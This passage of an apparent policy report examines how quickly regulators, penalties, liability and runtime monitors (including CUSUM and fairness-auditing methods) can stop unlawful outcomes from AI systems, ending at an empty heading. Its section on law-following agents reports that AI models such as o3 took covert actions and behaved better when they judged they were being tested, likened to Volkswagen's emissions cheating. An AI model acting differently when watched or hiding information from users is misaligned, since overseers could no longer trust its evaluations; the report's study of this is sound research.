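On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her.

Cruise met California's DMV on 3 October, the day after the crash, but the DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and the company's statements about their safety misleading. The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the video. Fuller disclosure at the first meeting could have halved the delay.

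On the same day, the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct how their software responded to collisions.

The DMV could act this quickly mainly because companies need a permit to run driverless cars on California's roads. It could suspend the permit without a court order or another authority's agreement. Its regulations allow immediate suspension if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company can demand a hearing afterwards. In Austin two years later, the school district also had video of Waymo's cars, but there was no state permit to suspend.

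Companies did not need a permit to offer a chatbot in Italy, so the Garante had none to withdraw. It relied instead on a GDPR provision that explicitly lets authorities restrict or ban data processing. It could act alone because OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, which meant there was no lead authority to wait for. OpenAI has since established itself in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally lead a similar case now. The Garante could still intervene urgently within Italy, but only for up to three months.

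Both authorities were also reacting to a striking event, and the company in each case had more to lose from a fight than from a pause. Neither was true of most of the unlawful outcomes in the earlier cases. An employer doesn't need a permit to use hiring software, and no single rejection is as alarming as the video of the San Francisco crash. In Australia and Michigan, the government was running the unlawful system itself, so the people best placed to stop it would have had to admit that it was wrong.

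### What a mistaken stop costs

A fast order can do harm too. Let *p* be the probability that the system is breaking the law as alleged, *h* the harm it does per day if it is, and *b* the value per day that people lose if it stops. On average, an interim stop does more good than harm if:

*p* × *h* > *b*

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency's software costs claimants €100,000 a day if the allegation is true, and switching it off would cost €20,000 a day in extra staff time and late payments. The agency should switch it off if the probability of a breach is above 20%. If it can disable just the check on back wages, at a cost of €1,000 a day, a probability above 1% is enough. A regulator that can impose narrow restrictions therefore needs much less evidence to justify acting early. When a harm is irreversible, *h* is larger and the threshold is even lower.

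The benefit can be hard to estimate, even afterwards. In 2023 the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the Italian order to study what programmers lost without ChatGPT, comparing over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also used tools for getting around internet blocks, so some probably kept using ChatGPT. A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Some people apparently did lose out, but the overall loss was small and short-lived. It would probably be larger now that many more people depend on such tools.

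Taking driverless cars off the road by mistake could lead to deaths. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as the company reports, suspending them means more injuries when their passengers travel in human-driven cars instead. That is a strong objection to suspending the whole fleet for a long time, but a much weaker one to keeping the cars away from school buses for a few weeks.

A temporary order can also have permanent effects on a company, and a later ruling in its favour might not undo them. Cruise could have applied to have its suspended permits reinstated, but it never carried paying passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. The suspension was not the only reason, since the business was losing a great deal of money and Cruise had damaged its credibility with regulators. US federal courts offer companies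 some protection by normally requiring a private applicant for an injunction to put up money that would compensate the other side if the injunction was wrongful. The federal government does not have to put up this money, and a company that a regulator stops by mistake may get nothing.

The right to be heard first also matters in practice, as it did for the claimants whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud. Companies such as X and OpenAI can defend themselves far better than those claimants could, but a regulator can misread their systems just as badly, especially if it has not yet seen the code. X is appealing its fine partly on the ground that the Commission denied it due process. If the court agrees, two years of work on the case could be wasted.

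These are good arguments for hearing a company before a fine or a permanent ban. They are weaker against a short, narrow order followed soon by a hearing, because such an order limits the harm from a mistake. They also do little to justify periods when nothing is happening in a case. In the proceedings against X, a longer wait after the company's reply would have protected it from a mistaken decision only if the Commission was using that time to examine the evidence.

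## Does the prospect of a later penalty prevent harm in the meantime?

Slow legal cases would matter less if the prospect of a penalty stopped companies from breaking the law in the first place. The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of this effect in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they can expect. In the simplest version, for someone who is neither drawn to risk nor afraid of it, a penalty deters if:

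*p* × *F* > *G*

*G* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of punishment and *F* is the size of the penalty. With AI systems, *G* is more often the money a company saves by testing less, launching earlier or leaving a doubtful feature switched on, because companies rarely plan the unlawful outcome itself. Waymo, for example, did not intend its cars to pass school buses illegally.

In this formula, a large penalty can make up for a small chance of punishment. If an authority catches half as many offenders but doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same and the authority needs fewer investigators. This works only if offenders can pay the larger fine.

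### What waiting does to a fine

A fine that a company will pay in several years costs it less than the same fine today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. If the company discounts future money at a rate *ρ* and the fine comes after *T* years, the condition becomes:

*p* × *F* × e^(−*ρT*) > *G*

Suppose a software firm can gain $10 million at once by selling a hiring tool without checking it for discrimination. It expects a 30% chance of a $50 million fine, and its discount rate is 10% a year. An immediate fine would have an expected cost of $15 million, so the firm would do the checks. If the fine takes four years, the expected cost in today's money is about $10.1 million, which is still just enough to deter the firm. If it takes five years, the expected cost falls to $9.1 million, and the firm does better by breaking the law.

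The discount rate greatly affects how long a fine can be delayed and still deter. A start-up that is short of cash might discount at 30% a year, and the same fine would then deter it only if it came within about 16 months. At 5%, the limit would be eight years. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years may ignore the fine altogether.

Reducing the probability of punishment from 30% to 20% would weaken the threat as much as delaying the punishment by four years. Delay can also lower that probability, because records disappear and firms close.

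Interest on the fine can offset the effect of the delay. If the authority charged interest at the firm's own discount rate, the fine after five years would be $82.4 million, which is worth $50 million today. Interest at 4% would keep the threat effective for almost seven years instead of four.

Interest on the fine is not enough if the breach keeps making money. In the last column of the table, the firm gains $4 million a year until the fine arrives and the breach ends, instead of gaining $10 million at the start. All amounts are in millions of dollars in today's money.

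| Years until the fine | Expected fine | Gain, if the firm gets it all at the start | Gain, if the firm earns $4 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 15.7 |

If the firm earns a profit each year, the threat of a fine stops deterring it when the delay reaches a little over three years. Charging full interest on the fine would raise that limit to about 4.7 years. With a shorter delay, the firm would do better not to start, but once it has started, each month it prolongs the case brings in more profit and postpones the fine.

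EU law sets maximum fines as a share of one year's worldwide turnover, for example 6% under the Digital Services Act. The maximum rises as the company grows, but it is the same for a five-year breach as for a one-year breach. Regulators can impose a higher fine for a longer breach, but only up to that maximum.

A daily fine can deter a firm however long the case takes, provided it is counted from the day the breach begins. A firm that earns $4 million a year from a breach earns about $11,000 a day. If it has a 30% chance of being punished, a fine of more than about $36,500 for each day of the breach, plus interest, would deter it. The Digital Services Act provides for daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but they run from a date that the Commission sets in a decision. They can speed up correction after the decision, but they don't increase the penalty for the years before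 it.

Counting penalties from the start of a breach can also discourage disclosure. A company that discovers an old breach already faces a large penalty, so it may fix the software without telling anyone. A lower rate for companies that promptly report and correct their own breaches would reduce that temptation.

### Daily fines in Congress and New York

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. The bill would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. The senators then tried to force a vote on it, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

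*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the penalty would be up to $250,000 per violation per day. With a 30% chance of punishment, the expected cost would be at most $75,000 per violation per day. A company could therefore still profit from a violation that earned it more than about $27 million a year, which is not much money for a large AI developer.

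Other proposals would go further. An earlier Warner bill would require companies to register their most advanced models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. Companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). In New York, a proposed extension of the state's AI safety law would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation could cost up to $90 million over 30 days (PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*).

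All three are only proposals, and they concern the safety of the most advanced models, so they would do little about an employer's hiring tool. New York City already has daily fines of up to $1,500 for violations involving such tools, but with only two complaints in two years, *p* is so small that even a much larger fine would probably change little.

### Does faster punishment deter better?

Delaying a penalty does not always weaken its deterrent effect. In 2001 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky gave university students a scenario about drunk driving and varied the likelihood, severity and timing of the punishment. The students were less willing to drive if punishment was more likely or more severe, but its timing made no difference.

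The economists Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler studied speed cameras in the Czech Republic, where some tickets went out quickly and others weeks or months later, partly at random. Drivers were less likely to pay on time if the ticket came late, but the researchers found no reliable effect of the delay on how fast people drove afterwards. In a laboratory experiment, Johannes Buckenmaier and colleagues found that people cheated least when punishment came either immediately or as late as possible. People may dislike waiting to find out whether they will be punished, which the discounting formula leaves out.

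Trials of quick punishment have had mixed results. In Honolulu, a trial with 493 people on probation tested a programme called HOPE, which jailed them for a few days, usually at once, for every missed appointment or failed drug test. A year later, 21% of the participants had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other places found no overall reduction in arrests. HOPE also made punishment more certain, so the lower arrest rate in Honolulu may not have been due to speed.

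These studies involve individuals and mostly short delays. Becker's theory may better predict how a company with a finance department responds to a four-year delay than how a driver responds to a late ticket. Studies of companies rarely separate the effect of a penalty's speed from the effect of its certainty. In a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found mixed results for single measures such as tougher penalties. Combinations, such as inspections with penalties and advice, worked more consistently.

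Publicity can hurt a company long before a final fine does. Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named employers it had penalised. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. However, how much a company loses from damage to its reputation depends on who was harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that US companies caught misreporting their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. For environmental violations, Karpoff found that companies lost roughly the amount of the legal penalties and no more.

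Bad publicity may do less to protect rejected job applicants and benefit claimants than a robotaxi company's passengers. Passengers can take their money elsewhere, as investors can when a company misreports its accounts, but applicants and claimants, like most people harmed by pollution, don't do business with the company responsible.

On this evidence, making punishment more certain would probably deter more unlawful outcomes than making it faster. Faster punishment would still end those outcomes sooner.

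### When is liability enough?

The legal economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when society can rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it needs safety rules beforehand. He compared the two on four points: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each approach costs to run.

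Liability has an advantage over regulation when the company knows more than the regulator. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to choose precautions that suit its own product, while a regulator might prescribe the wrong ones. AI providers usually know far more about their software than regulators do. For example, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a fault that the Austin school district could only film. But a company may know little about how its software treats people if it has never measured the effects. A regulator that collects results from hundreds of employers could know more about discrimination in hiring than any single employer does.

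Liability is a weak deterrent when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up has $50 million and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety, even if spending $5 million a year would remove the risk. Large AI companies could easily pay for the harm in most of this report's cases, but they might not be able to pay for a major cyberattack or an epidemic.

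Compulsory insurance could help prevent harm if insurers charged careful companies less. But insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity practices much, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report from a meeting of lawyers and computer scientists.

A company can also escape liability because nobody sues. According to Shavell, this can happen when the harm is spread thinly over many victims, appears only after many years, or is hard to trace to a particular company. All three can occur with hiring software. Even when victims sue, a public agency may have legal protection. Michigan's claimants needed almost seven years to establish that they could seek damages.

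Liability costs less than safety rules, because courts deal only with the cases in which something went wrong, while everyone has to follow a rule. If 10,000 companies use a harmless chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, requiring each to commission an audit would waste a lot of money.

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), Shavell distinguished three times when the law can act: before a dangerous act, after the act but before any harm, and after harm has occurred. For a robotaxi company, these could be a permit, a fine for passing a school bus, and damages for injuring a child. Damages did not apply to the illegal passes in Austin, because the cars had not hit anyone. A fine for the act can also be much smaller than damages for the harm. If one pass in 10,000 injured a child and the harm were valued at $10 million, a fine of $1,000 for every pass would create the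 same incentive as full damages for every injury, and even a company with little money could pay it.

Liability alone seems most suitable for harm that is visible, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, such as an ordinary robotaxi crash. Hiring and benefits software fails Shavell's test for relying on liability alone, mainly because victims may not sue, as do the most dangerous models, because their providers may be unable to pay. Both cases present a good argument for rules that apply before harm occurs, though liability can remain as a backup.

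### What European and American victims can claim

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. This would have helped with attribution, including for job applicants who suspected discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

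The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates, as Waymo did with its August release.

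The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss. A child hit by a robotaxi could claim under it, but a rejected applicant or a family whose benefits an agency wrongly cut would have to rely on other laws.

American proposals are broader, but none had become law by early October 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would let people sue AI developers for financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*). On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give them more incentive to prevent attacks by AI agents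 (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Agents that refuse to break the law

All these penalties fall on people and companies. An AI agent does not fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, and by default it has no conscience that would make it refuse an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them. Such an agent would refuse unlawful orders and would not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones.

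An agent's lack of fear would matter less if the organisation behind it always had enough to lose from a penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability for developers and users is useful, and present their proposal as a complement to it. They think the proposal is needed most in government, where officials and agencies are often immune from lawsuits. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing government staff with agents that obeyed every order would remove that protection.

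In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, Sandra Palmen's internal warning did not stop the repayment demands. An AI agent built only to obey would not have written such a warning. An agent that refused to issue the demands would have been harder to ignore, unless the tax office could replace it with a more obedient one.

The proposal depends on developers being able to tell whether an agent really obeys the law. An agent may obey the law only when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that behaved similarly, recognising emissions tests and reducing pollution only during them. The company's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

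In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its users. The share of tests in which it took such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But its reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of being in a test, and it behaved better when it treated the situation as a test. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

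Better tests can reduce this problem. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and developers can similarly check samples of an agent's real work. An imperfect design can still prevent many unlawful outcomes, and liability can cover the rest. But weakening liability or outside checks because an agent had passed its tests would be a mistake.

Another objection is that law is too vague for a machine to follow. Many legal scholars thought programmers would have to translate statutes into code, which cannot capture a standard such as "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can read laws in ordinary language, search for new rulings and consult a lawyer in hard cases. According to their workshop report, GPT-3.5 got at best a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. In one study, language models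 judged carelessness much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs.

An agent that does well on law exams may still misapply the law at work. Exam questions state the relevant facts, but an agent in a benefits office may not know that a payment was back wages. Laws differ between jurisdictions, and published rulings often leave out part of the judge's reasoning. The developer also has to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose when the two conflict. Asking a lawyer each time would solve some of these problems but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

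Many unlawful outcomes raise easier questions. The imaginary benefits agency's rule about back wages is clear, and a capable agent with the right payment records could follow it. Robodebt also broke a rule that government lawyers understood before the scheme began. Its software could not read a statute, and neither can much of the simple automation that agencies still use.

Even if agents could obey every law perfectly, people might not want them to. Legislators write some rules expecting the police to enforce them only occasionally, and people often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. If everyone relied on agents that refused to break any rule, forgotten or badly written laws could suddenly have a large effect. Agents might also refuse unfairly. The workshop participants discussed an agent that learns that men commit more violent crime and refuses a man's request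 that it would accept from a woman.

O'Keefe and colleagues limit the strictest version of their proposal to high-stakes uses, such as government, and to a set of laws that includes the core of constitutional and criminal law. This answers much of the objection, but a list limited to that core could leave out the ordinary benefits rules that an agency's software is most likely to break. A longer list would be easy to defend for public agencies, because a benefits office has no claim to break the rules on what it owes people, even if a driver may want some leeway on the speed limit.

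## How quickly can a monitor inside the system detect unlawful outcomes?

An AI agent designed to obey the law may still misinterpret it, and most benefits and hiring software cannot interpret law. A deployer could therefore add a *runtime monitor*, software that checks a system's actions or results as it runs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Many organisations already use such monitors to catch technical faults, but these often miss unlawful decisions. A monitor for unlawful outcomes could shorten detection from months to hours if it had a quick way to identify which outcomes were unlawful.

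### Rules, rates and judgement

The simplest monitor is a rule check on every action. A driverless car can compare its speed with the legal limit many times a second and alert its operator if it is speeding. One reading is enough, so detection is almost instant. But the check depends on accurate data. If roadworks have lowered the limit and the car's map is out of date, the check will miss an illegal speed. The rule about stopped school buses is nearly as precise as a speed limit, yet on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A rule check that relied on the same answer would not have detected the violation.

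Rule checks suit laws that depend on facts already in the system's records, such as laws that set a deadline, require a notice or give a formula for a payment. The imaginary benefits agency could check whether any deduction was based on a payment that an employer had marked as back wages.

Some rules apply to a series of actions. For example, a customer-service agent might lawfully ask about an illness to process an insurance claim, then break data protection law by using the answer to choose an advertisement. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss this. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's messages and tool use into a list of events, labels each with the type of data and its purpose, and checks the list against duties under the GDPR.

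Detecting unequal refusal rates requires a statistical monitor, because no single refusal reveals them. The monitor compares how often the system refuses people from different groups and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. This method works for much of discrimination law, as long as the deployer has data on people's group membership. An alarm does not establish a breach. In hiring, for example, the employer may be able to justify the difference. The alarm also does not identify which applicants would otherwise have got an interview.

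A monitor can also look for unfairness in a single decision. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed one for an imaginary university that uses software to score applicants for its doctoral programme. The monitor generates fictional applicants who closely resemble the real one, runs them through the same software and alerts an employee if a small difference in the application causes a large difference in the score. It could flag the first unfair score without needing hundreds of others for comparison. But somebody has to define which applicants are similar, and the monitor can miss errors that the software makes consistently. It would not have flagged the benefits agency's software, which treated everyone with back wages alike.

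Many laws use standards that can't be reduced to a formula, such as bans on misleading customers or harassing people. For these, a deployer can have a language model read each action and judge whether it looks unlawful. Such a model could have compared the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the airline's fare rules. AI providers already do something similar to enforce their own content policies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes fast filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower models that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic log reviews. The main risk is that the judging model makes the same mistake as the system it monitors, especially if both are built on the same base model.

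These monitors cannot detect some breaches. A monitor could not have told from Grok's images whether the people in them had consented. X's failure to mention Grok in its risk assessments, if it was a breach, happened before the images existed, so a monitor that checked only the images could not have found it. When lawyers disagree about what a law means, a monitor can only apply somebody's interpretation. If Australia's Department of Human Services had written a rule check for Robodebt based on its own view of income averaging, the check would have approved every debt.

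### A running score

Even a well-run agency makes some unlawful decisions by mistake, so an alarm after every one would be useless for detecting a new fault. But if the agency waits for overwhelming evidence, the fault harms more people. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method for balancing false alarms against delay. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals frequently use it to monitor surgeons' results.

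Suppose that 1% of another agency's decisions are normally unlawful, and a faulty update raises this to 5%. The monitor gives each checked decision a score, *Z*, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the 5% rate than at the 1% rate:

- unlawful decision: *Z* = ln(0.05 / 0.01) ≈ +1.61
- lawful decision: *Z* = ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ −0.041

It adds up the scores but never lets the total, *W*, fall below zero:

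*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total, *W*, reaches a threshold, *h*. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later problem.

While the unlawful share is 1%, a typical hundred decisions contain one unlawful one, and their scores add up to about −2.5. The total therefore keeps returning to zero. At 5%, a typical hundred add up to about +4.1, so the total rises by an average of 0.041 per decision. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, *D*, which measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart:

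*D* = 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0413

If the total gains *D* per decision, it takes about *h* / *D* decisions to reach the threshold.

The limit on false alarms follows from a property of fair bets. A gambler's stake could grow fivefold with every unlawful decision and shrink by about 4% with every lawful one, which are the same two ratios before taking logarithms. At the normal 1% rate, this bet is fair because the gains and losses cancel out on average. A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000. Similarly, the running total of scores from any given decision has at most a 1 in e^*h* chance of ever reaching *h*. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains how Gary Lorden used this in 1971 to prove that false alarms occur, on average, no more often than once in e^*h* decisions.

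If the agency accepts one false alarm per million checked decisions, *h* is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The delay is then 13.8 / 0.0413, or about 335 checked decisions. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 56 decisions to the delay.

Better software using the same information could not improve much on this figure. Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, no method has a meaningfully shorter average delay in the worst case than CUSUM, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure. The proofs assume that decisions are independent and that the monitor knows both rates, which a real agency would have to estimate.

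Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the unlawful share rose only to 2%, the scores would still fall on average, so this monitor could miss the change for a very long time. A monitor designed to detect a rise to 2% would need about 3,500 checked decisions. Differences between groups can be similarly hard to detect. Suppose a hiring tool that has selected 30% of both men and women starts selecting 24% of equally qualified women. With the same limit on false alarms, a CUSUM monitor would need about 1,540 women's applications to detect the change. If the women's rate fell only to 27%, it would need about 6,300, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

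The monitor also needs a lawful baseline. Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start, so a monitor that took its baseline from the scheme's first months would have had no rise to detect.

### Ninety days for an answer

For each of the 335 decisions, the monitor needs a *ground truth*, the correct answer about whether that outcome was lawful. If a rule check can supply it instantly, and the agency makes 20,000 decisions a week around the clock, the alarm comes in under three hours. But suppose a reviewer has to obtain payroll records and hear from the claimant, which takes 90 days, and the agency can review only a random 2% of decisions. Collecting enough decisions would then take about six days, and getting the answers would take another 90.

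| Decisions a week | Share checked | Wait for each answer | Time from the rise to the alarm | Unlawful outcomes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | all | none | 2.8 hours | 17 |
| 20,000 | all | 90 days | 90 days | 12,900 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 90 days | 96 days | 13,700 |
| 100 | all | none | 23 days | 17 |
| 100 | 2% | 90 days | 3.5 years | 900 |

At the larger agency, doubling the number of reviews would bring the alarm forward by about three days, while cutting the time per review from 90 days to 30 would bring it forward by 60. A faster computer would save almost no time. The smaller agency makes 100 decisions a week, so a 2% sample contains two a week, and gathering the sample alone would take over three years. If it reviewed every decision instead, the alarm would come after about 113 days. In all of these cases, the delay depends mainly on how quickly the agency can get the ground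 truth, and for how many decisions.

Some laws depend on outcomes that take even longer to emerge. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. To check whether it wrongly labels black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, a monitor has to know who reoffended, which researchers usually measure over two years. Medicine has the same problem. *CGR-CUSUM* compares methods for spotting hospitals whose implants fail too often, and finds that a CUSUM based on whether each implant failed within a year detects problems about a year later than methods that count failures as they happen. The faster methods also flagged very different hospitals, so some of their extra speed may have come from being less accurate.

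*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a deteriorating mental-health model that made 300 predictions a day. A monitor that received the correct answers immediately raised an alarm soon after the deterioration began, but one that received them a month late raised none during the test. This was nearly inevitable because the test covered only about 34 days. The result still illustrates how an organisation that reviews a monitor's results too early can mistake the absence of an alarm for good news.

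Imperfect judgments made immediately can be more useful for monitoring than perfect ones that arrive after 90 days. Suppose the larger agency uses a language model to judge every decision immediately, and the model flags 90% of the unlawful ones and 2% of the lawful ones. When the unlawful share rises from 1% to 5%, the model goes from flagging 2.9% of decisions to flagging 6.4%. A CUSUM on these flags, with the same limit on false alarms, would detect the change after about 835 decisions, or seven hours. About 42 unlawful outcomes would have occurred by then.

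The agency would still need some slow, careful reviews to find out how often the model is wrong. If the model began to flag 5.6% of lawful decisions instead of 2%, perhaps because claimants had started using a new form, the number of flags would rise just as much without any new unlawful outcomes. And if the model misapplied the back-wages rule in the same way as the agency's software, it would flag none of the resulting cuts.

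One legal decision sometimes settles a whole class of cases. After an Australian tribunal found income averaging unlawful in March 2017, a simple rule check could have flagged every later debt based only on averaged income. The department's own software had calculated these debts, so finding them did not require a statistical test.

### Fairness monitors since 2023

Most research on monitoring deployed systems for possible legal breaches concerns fairness between groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that observe a system's decisions without access to its code. After each decision, they update an estimate of how biased the system has been so far, with a margin of error. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of this research, explains that a monitor can easily measure how fair a finite series of decisions has been, but cannot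 establish how fair the system will be in the long run without assumptions about how the world changes.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), by Ben Chugg and colleagues, uses the gambling idea more directly. An imaginary sceptic starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the system will treat two groups differently. If the system is fair, the chance that she ever has more than €20 is at most 5%. An auditor can therefore check her winnings after every decision and declare the system unfair once she passes €20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a fair system. An ordinary significance test loses this protection if the auditor keeps checking until the result seems significant. The betting method suits a single audit because it limits the chance of ever making a false accusation, while CUSUM suits permanent monitoring because it limits how often false alarms occur. *Adaptive auditing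 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the protection to auditors who choose their next test cases based on earlier results.

Regulators and other outsiders may have only a limited number of test cases. In experiments on standard datasets, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that audits with limited test cases were often inconclusive when the difference between groups was close to the legal limit. Seeing the system's numerical scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions could greatly reduce the number of tests needed to compare approval rates, but it helped little in the close cases. Comparing approval rates only among people who deserved approval required more data, which the paper attributes to the smaller pool of such people. A regulator could therefore use this method to find the worst offenders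 quickly, but it would be less useful against a company that stays near the limit.

Tests of fairness monitors on changing systems have had mixed results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a CUSUM monitor to 21 combinations of model and dataset with a simulated gradual loss of fairness. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately, because an adjustment meant to make them fairer had never brought them within the usual limit. It flagged five others seven or eight steps after the change began, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the measure of unfairness rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, above the limit of 0.1, but the excess was too small and brief to trigger the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each change, so the results don't show how often real systems become unfair.

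An alarm threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on artificial patient data for 16 diseases. At the paper's standard threshold, the monitor raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real changes. These errors depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. If real hospitals differ in the same way, a provider could not use one threshold for every customer.

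Small deployers may also get too many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with tools that detect changes in a system's data. One common measure, the population stability index, often raised false alarms when it was given fewer than about 200 cases at a time. A standard correction for repeated testing made false alarms much rarer but often made the monitor worse at detecting real changes.

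An alarm about unequal treatment does not identify the cause, so finding the cause can still be slow even if detection is fast. Roy and colleagues also built a tool to diagnose why a model treats groups differently. It was right in all 144 cases where they gave it a correct list of the data that might stand in for a patient's group, such as neighbourhood for income. When they gave it the wrong list, it failed in all 48 cases with no indication of an error.

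*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) probably presents the best example with real decisions, a monitor for people without specialist training. A user can state a fairness rule in about one line, and the software plots the relevant rates and marks violations in red. The researchers connected it to a public EU database in which large platforms have to explain their moderation decisions, and which receives about 5.5 million records a day from Instagram alone.

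When applied to Google Play's decisions from December 2025, the monitor showed that software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators were working. A regulator watching live could have noticed this pattern within a week or two, since each record lists the language and whether the decision was automated.

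Automated moderation is not in itself unlawful. Somebody would have to review the removed content to find out whether German users suffered more wrongful removals at weekends. The monitor was fast because what it measured required no legal judgement. The researchers also ran it on past records, so the test did not show how quickly a regulator or platform would have acted on a live alert.

### Law at machine speed

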